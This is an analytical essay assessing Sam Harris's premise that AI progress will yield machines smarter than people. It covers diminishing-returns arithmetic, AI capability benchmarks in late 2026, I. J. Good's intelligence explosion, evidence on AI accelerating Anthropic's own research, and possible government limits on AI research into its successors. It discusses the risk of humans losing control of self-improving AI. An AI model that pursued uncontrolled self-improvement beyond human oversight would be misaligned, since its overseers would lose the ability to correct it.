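Machines could keep improving forever without becoming more capable than people. Suppose a machine's ability starts at 0 and rises by 1 unit in the first decade, 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Its ability is about 1.998 after ten decades and never passes 2. The machine overtakes people in the third decade if human ability is 1.6 on this scale, but never does if human ability is 2.5.

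Shrinking gains do not always run into a limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any number, although the total takes more than 12,000 steps to pass 10. So Harris must also claim either that improvement has no limit or that the limit lies above human ability.

Whether progress appears to be slowing also depends on the scale used to measure it. A graph of accuracy can flatten towards its ceiling while the machine is still becoming much more useful. A program that gets 90% of its steps right makes a mistake about once in 10 steps. At 95% it makes one in 20, and at 97.5% one in 40. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, and accuracy can never pass 100%, but the length of job the program can do between mistakes doubles each time.

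### Reasons to put the limit above people

Two of Harris's assumptions support the claim that continued progress leads to machines more capable than people. The first is that intelligence is information processing in physical systems. If so, it need not be limited to brains, and since the brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible, machines could match people. The second is that people are not at the peak of intelligence, and probably not near it, so machines could surpass them.

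He offers little argument for this, but it is easy to defend. Evolution had to build a brain that runs on about 20 watts, fits through the birth canal and sends signals at around 100 metres per second. A data centre has none of these constraints. People with very similar brains also differ a great deal in what they can work out, so the typical person clearly falls short of what even a human brain can do.

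Programs have for years beaten the best human players at two narrow skills, chess and Go. The limit for broader abilities could in principle be lower, but it would be a strange coincidence if it were exactly the level evolution happened to reach in humans.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

If intelligence is a collection of abilities with no overall order, "smarter than people" may have no clear meaning. Bostrom answered this objection by describing a mind that differs from a human mind only in speed. Harris used the same idea in his talk, imagining an AI no smarter than a team of Stanford researchers but a million times faster. It would do about 20,000 years of their intellectual work in a week.

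The reply is logically valid, because we can see that the faster team gets more done without ranking different kinds of thought. But Harris's figure of a million compares the speed of electronic circuits with that of biochemical ones, and an AI may need a great many circuit operations for one thought. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that today's AI works at about 10 times human speed. Since it also works nights and weekends, he expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person, or about a year's work.

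Faster thinking also helps less when progress depends on slow experiments. The business writer Gautam Mukunda argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that curing cancer takes experiments on living systems, which can take years to respond. A mind running a million times faster would spend most of those years waiting for results.

Another answer is to give up the single scale. The philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the objection in 2010, thought the argument needs only some ability that machines can use to build machines with more of it, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The definition of advanced AI doesn't need a scale either, because one can check it job by job. The economist Noah Smith, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), compares AI to a submarine, which will never paddle its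 fins but goes faster than any fish.

The objection does matter for timing. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson at Overcoming Bias, asks whether an AI that excels in a few key areas can easily learn the rest. It can if intelligence comes from a few general tricks for learning. But if intelligence is a large library of separate skills, developers must work on each one, and superhuman ability in mathematics may help little with law or management. Hanson leans towards the second view, which would make progress slower and more uneven but gives no reason why developers could not eventually cover all the skills.

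### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has most clearly passed people in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In July 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, according to Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* OpenAI's models later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. AI has solved hundreds of open problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*

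The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown just as fast. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, while Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could then test. Anthropic estimates that the length now doubles about every four months. These figures require success only about half the time. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's limit was about three hours.

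The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a similar picture. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam explains Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's task length, and uses it to estimate that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about 11 hours with 80% success. By the same rule, Fable 5.2 would reach about 22 hours, nearly three working days, and a rise of 14 points a year would mean that task length doubles every 4.3 months.

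Work inside AI companies is messier than the tests. Naam cites OpenAI's data from the first seven months of 2026, when models succeeded without human help on 86% of the company's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a day's work consisted of 32 such tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, the models would finish fewer than one day in a hundred without help. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a model can often notice a mistake and try again, but it helps explain how the same systems can pass day-long tests and still need supervision. Naam concedes that the test results and OpenAI's data also cover different tasks.

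AI does worst where the answer is hard to check or the problem is hard to state. In economics, David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich built a system that writes whole papers on the effects of government policies. An AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 of these papers. Hindustan Times compares this with a check of 100 human papers from leading journals, in which one in ten had a grave error. The comparison is unfair because the human papers had already passed peer review. Another experiment found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in a theory paper but cannot yet replace the person who first suspects the flaw.

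AI systems are weaker still at everyday visual judgement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes a test that involves working out what a scene implies, such as whether another book would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best AI system, scored 53.6%.

### How much of the threshold AI has passed

To count as advanced, AI must outperform people at most intellectual work, including improving AI. Systems of late 2026 meet this standard in mathematical proof, and they meet or nearly meet it in programming when tasks are well specified. They probably don't meet it in most office and laboratory jobs, and they don't meet it in AI research. Naam cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completes none alone.

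Noah Smith disagrees, writing in July that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, "is certainly here", though he accepted that people remain better at some mental tasks. The dispute is partly about what these terms mean, because a system can answer hard questions better than nearly everyone and still be a poor replacement for an employee who has to decide which questions to ask.

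A halt today would therefore come before advanced AI but leave people with some superhuman machines. If progress stopped in December 2026, mathematicians would still have tools that can prove theorems they can't, and companies would still have AI that can write code around the clock. People could also spend decades finding new uses for both. Harris pictured machines smarter than people only if progress continued, but in some subjects they would now exist even if it stopped.

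In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam says he thinks that running more copies won't be enough to close the rest of the gap. He finds that teams of AI agents get through many problems faster, but that each added agent contributes less to solving harder ones, and the gains may stop altogether. Few experiments support this, and many people credit a large team of agents with the Navier–Stokes proof. Still, large teams are well suited to problems with checkable answers, where one success among thousands of attempts is enough, while a good business strategy is harder to pick out from thousands of candidates.

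### Good's intelligence explosion

Harris then claims that machines smarter than people will begin to improve themselves, and that we could lose control of the process. He took this idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Good imagined a machine that outperforms any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recalls his conclusion that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

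Good's reasoning shows that the machines would keep getting better, but not that they would improve faster and faster. Their rate of improvement depends on whether the researchers get better faster than the research gets harder.

Suppose AI running on a fixed number of chips does all the research, and its first doubling in research ability takes a year. It then does twice as much research per year. If the second doubling needs twice as much research as the first, it also takes a year. If it needs four times as much, it takes two years.

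| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Time taken by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4 weeks | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 4 times | 512 years | 1,023 years |

In the first row, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Real machines would reach physical limits long before that, but the early part of such a curve is what people call an intelligence explosion. In the last row there is no explosion, and after a few doublings people might not notice any progress within their lifetimes. Ability still passes every fixed level eventually, unless some other limit intervenes, which is all Harris's premise requires.

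### The 2026 dispute over self-improvement

People now disagree about which row fits AI research. Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which would put AI well below the middle row. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and that powerful models help to train smaller ones. He also expects that AI will eventually improve itself without people. But he thinks each step will keep needing much more compute and effort than the last, unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

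The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as they are in chipmaking.

The main evidence on the other side comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks working inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though they had little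 confidence in that finding.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it:

1. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better methods. Compute did not speed up, so methods must have improved more than twice as fast. If they normally supply half of all progress, they must have improved three times as fast. If they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
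2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up the methods by a given factor takes the square of that factor in extra work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses factors of 2 to 3, which give 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the pace takes still more. Her rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

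Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. That fits well but may do so by chance, because the figure comes from informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

Cotra fears that the speedup will compound, and notes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also supports Naam. If ten times as much work yields only twice the progress, and the required multiple keeps rising, then AI has to keep improving quickly just to maintain the new speed. A large speedup leads to an explosion only if each improvement in AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty takes away.

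METR's figures can't show whether that is happening. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the evaluators' own warnings that the score covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that outsiders who look only at released models see much less sign of a speedup.

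Critics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* add that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding on training compute doesn't fully address this criticism, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running its AI assistants.

People still do a necessary part of the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Patel expects this to change soon, because machines can check results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics works well for making training code run faster, but less well for choosing a research direction that may take a year and a huge training run to test.

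Some outcomes fall between Naam's and an explosion. Mukunda cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought that gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one. Such a speedup would be an enormous shock, but it would not be endless, since even this model assumes that returns fall as software approaches its limits.

### Slow change outside the laboratories

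Some sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that the world will change quickly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how fast AI changes things will depend more on people and organisations than on what the systems can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

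There is good evidence that AI's effects have been slow so far. In July, Noah Smith observed that most people still lived much as before and that productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Imas, who now studies the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, finds the wider economy almost unchanged despite exponential gains in what AI agents can do. He suspects that larger effects will come only once agents work well together. Mukunda compares AI to the scientists at Los Alamos, who designed the atomic bomb. Their laboratory received 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium received 80%.

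None of this counts against Harris's third premise, which is about how capable machines become, not how soon they change the economy. A machine could be better than people at most intellectual work for years before companies reorganised to use it. Slow adoption matters to the premise only if it cuts off research funding. Hanson thinks that is a real danger, because he sees AI companies' revenue levelling off far below what would justify their spending. A funding slump would delay advanced AI, but past slumps have ended.

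### Getting there without an explosion

Ordinary progress may be enough to produce advanced AI fairly soon. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is a rough stand-in for a job that needs sustained judgement. Starting from 22 hours, AI would need about 6.5 doublings to reach it, or 2.3 years at one doubling every 4.3 months. Starting from the 15 minutes in OpenAI's research data, it would need 13 doublings, or 4.6 years. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 23 years from the first starting point and 46 from the second.

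These calculations could easily be wrong. In OpenAI's data, the models did about as well in July as over the whole seven months, so the real research tasks showed little sign of the doubling seen in the tests. Year-long tasks may also need abilities that shorter tasks would not reveal, such as learning steadily from experience. But if the doublings continue at any steady rate, the choice between 22 hours and 15 minutes affects only the date. The calculation does not assume that progress speeds up.

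The third premise therefore looks likely to be true, though for a different reason from the one Harris gave. Continued improvement does not guarantee machines smarter than people, but they are likely because physics allows intelligence beyond the brain's, AI has already passed people in several hard subjects, and no one has found a barrier specific to the others. The remaining doubt is mostly about open-ended judgement, where there are fewer good tests and less progress to extrapolate.

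### Would an explosion happen if it were possible?

In November 2026 Noah Smith argued that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. He reasons that if AI sets off an explosion at some threshold, continued progress will reach that threshold. Halving the rate of progress would only delay the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe people could arrange one. He quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that laws against them merely ensure "that someone else will get them first".

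The conclusion follows if "possible" means that AI development, continuing as it does now, will reach the threshold. But then it amounts to little more than the claim that the explosion will happen if nothing prevents it. If "possible" means only that the laws of physics allow some machine that could set off an explosion, the conclusion does not follow, because progress might approach a limit just below the threshold, like the series that never passes 2.

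The threshold may also move. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on the supply of chips as well as the machines' ability, because AI researchers need compute for experiments. If chips became scarce while the remaining ideas became harder to find, an AI system that would have started an explosion when chips were plentiful might not start one later, so a slowdown could prevent an explosion as well as delay it.

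Governments could also prevent an intelligence explosion without a complete halt, by letting human researchers go on improving AI but limiting how much research AI systems do on their own successors. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, for the same reasons as other selective bans, and it would have to last as long as the explosion remained possible. Vinge's argument about competition between governments is a good reason to expect that some country would eventually break the rule, but governments could also judge that losing control of AI would be worse for them than coming second.
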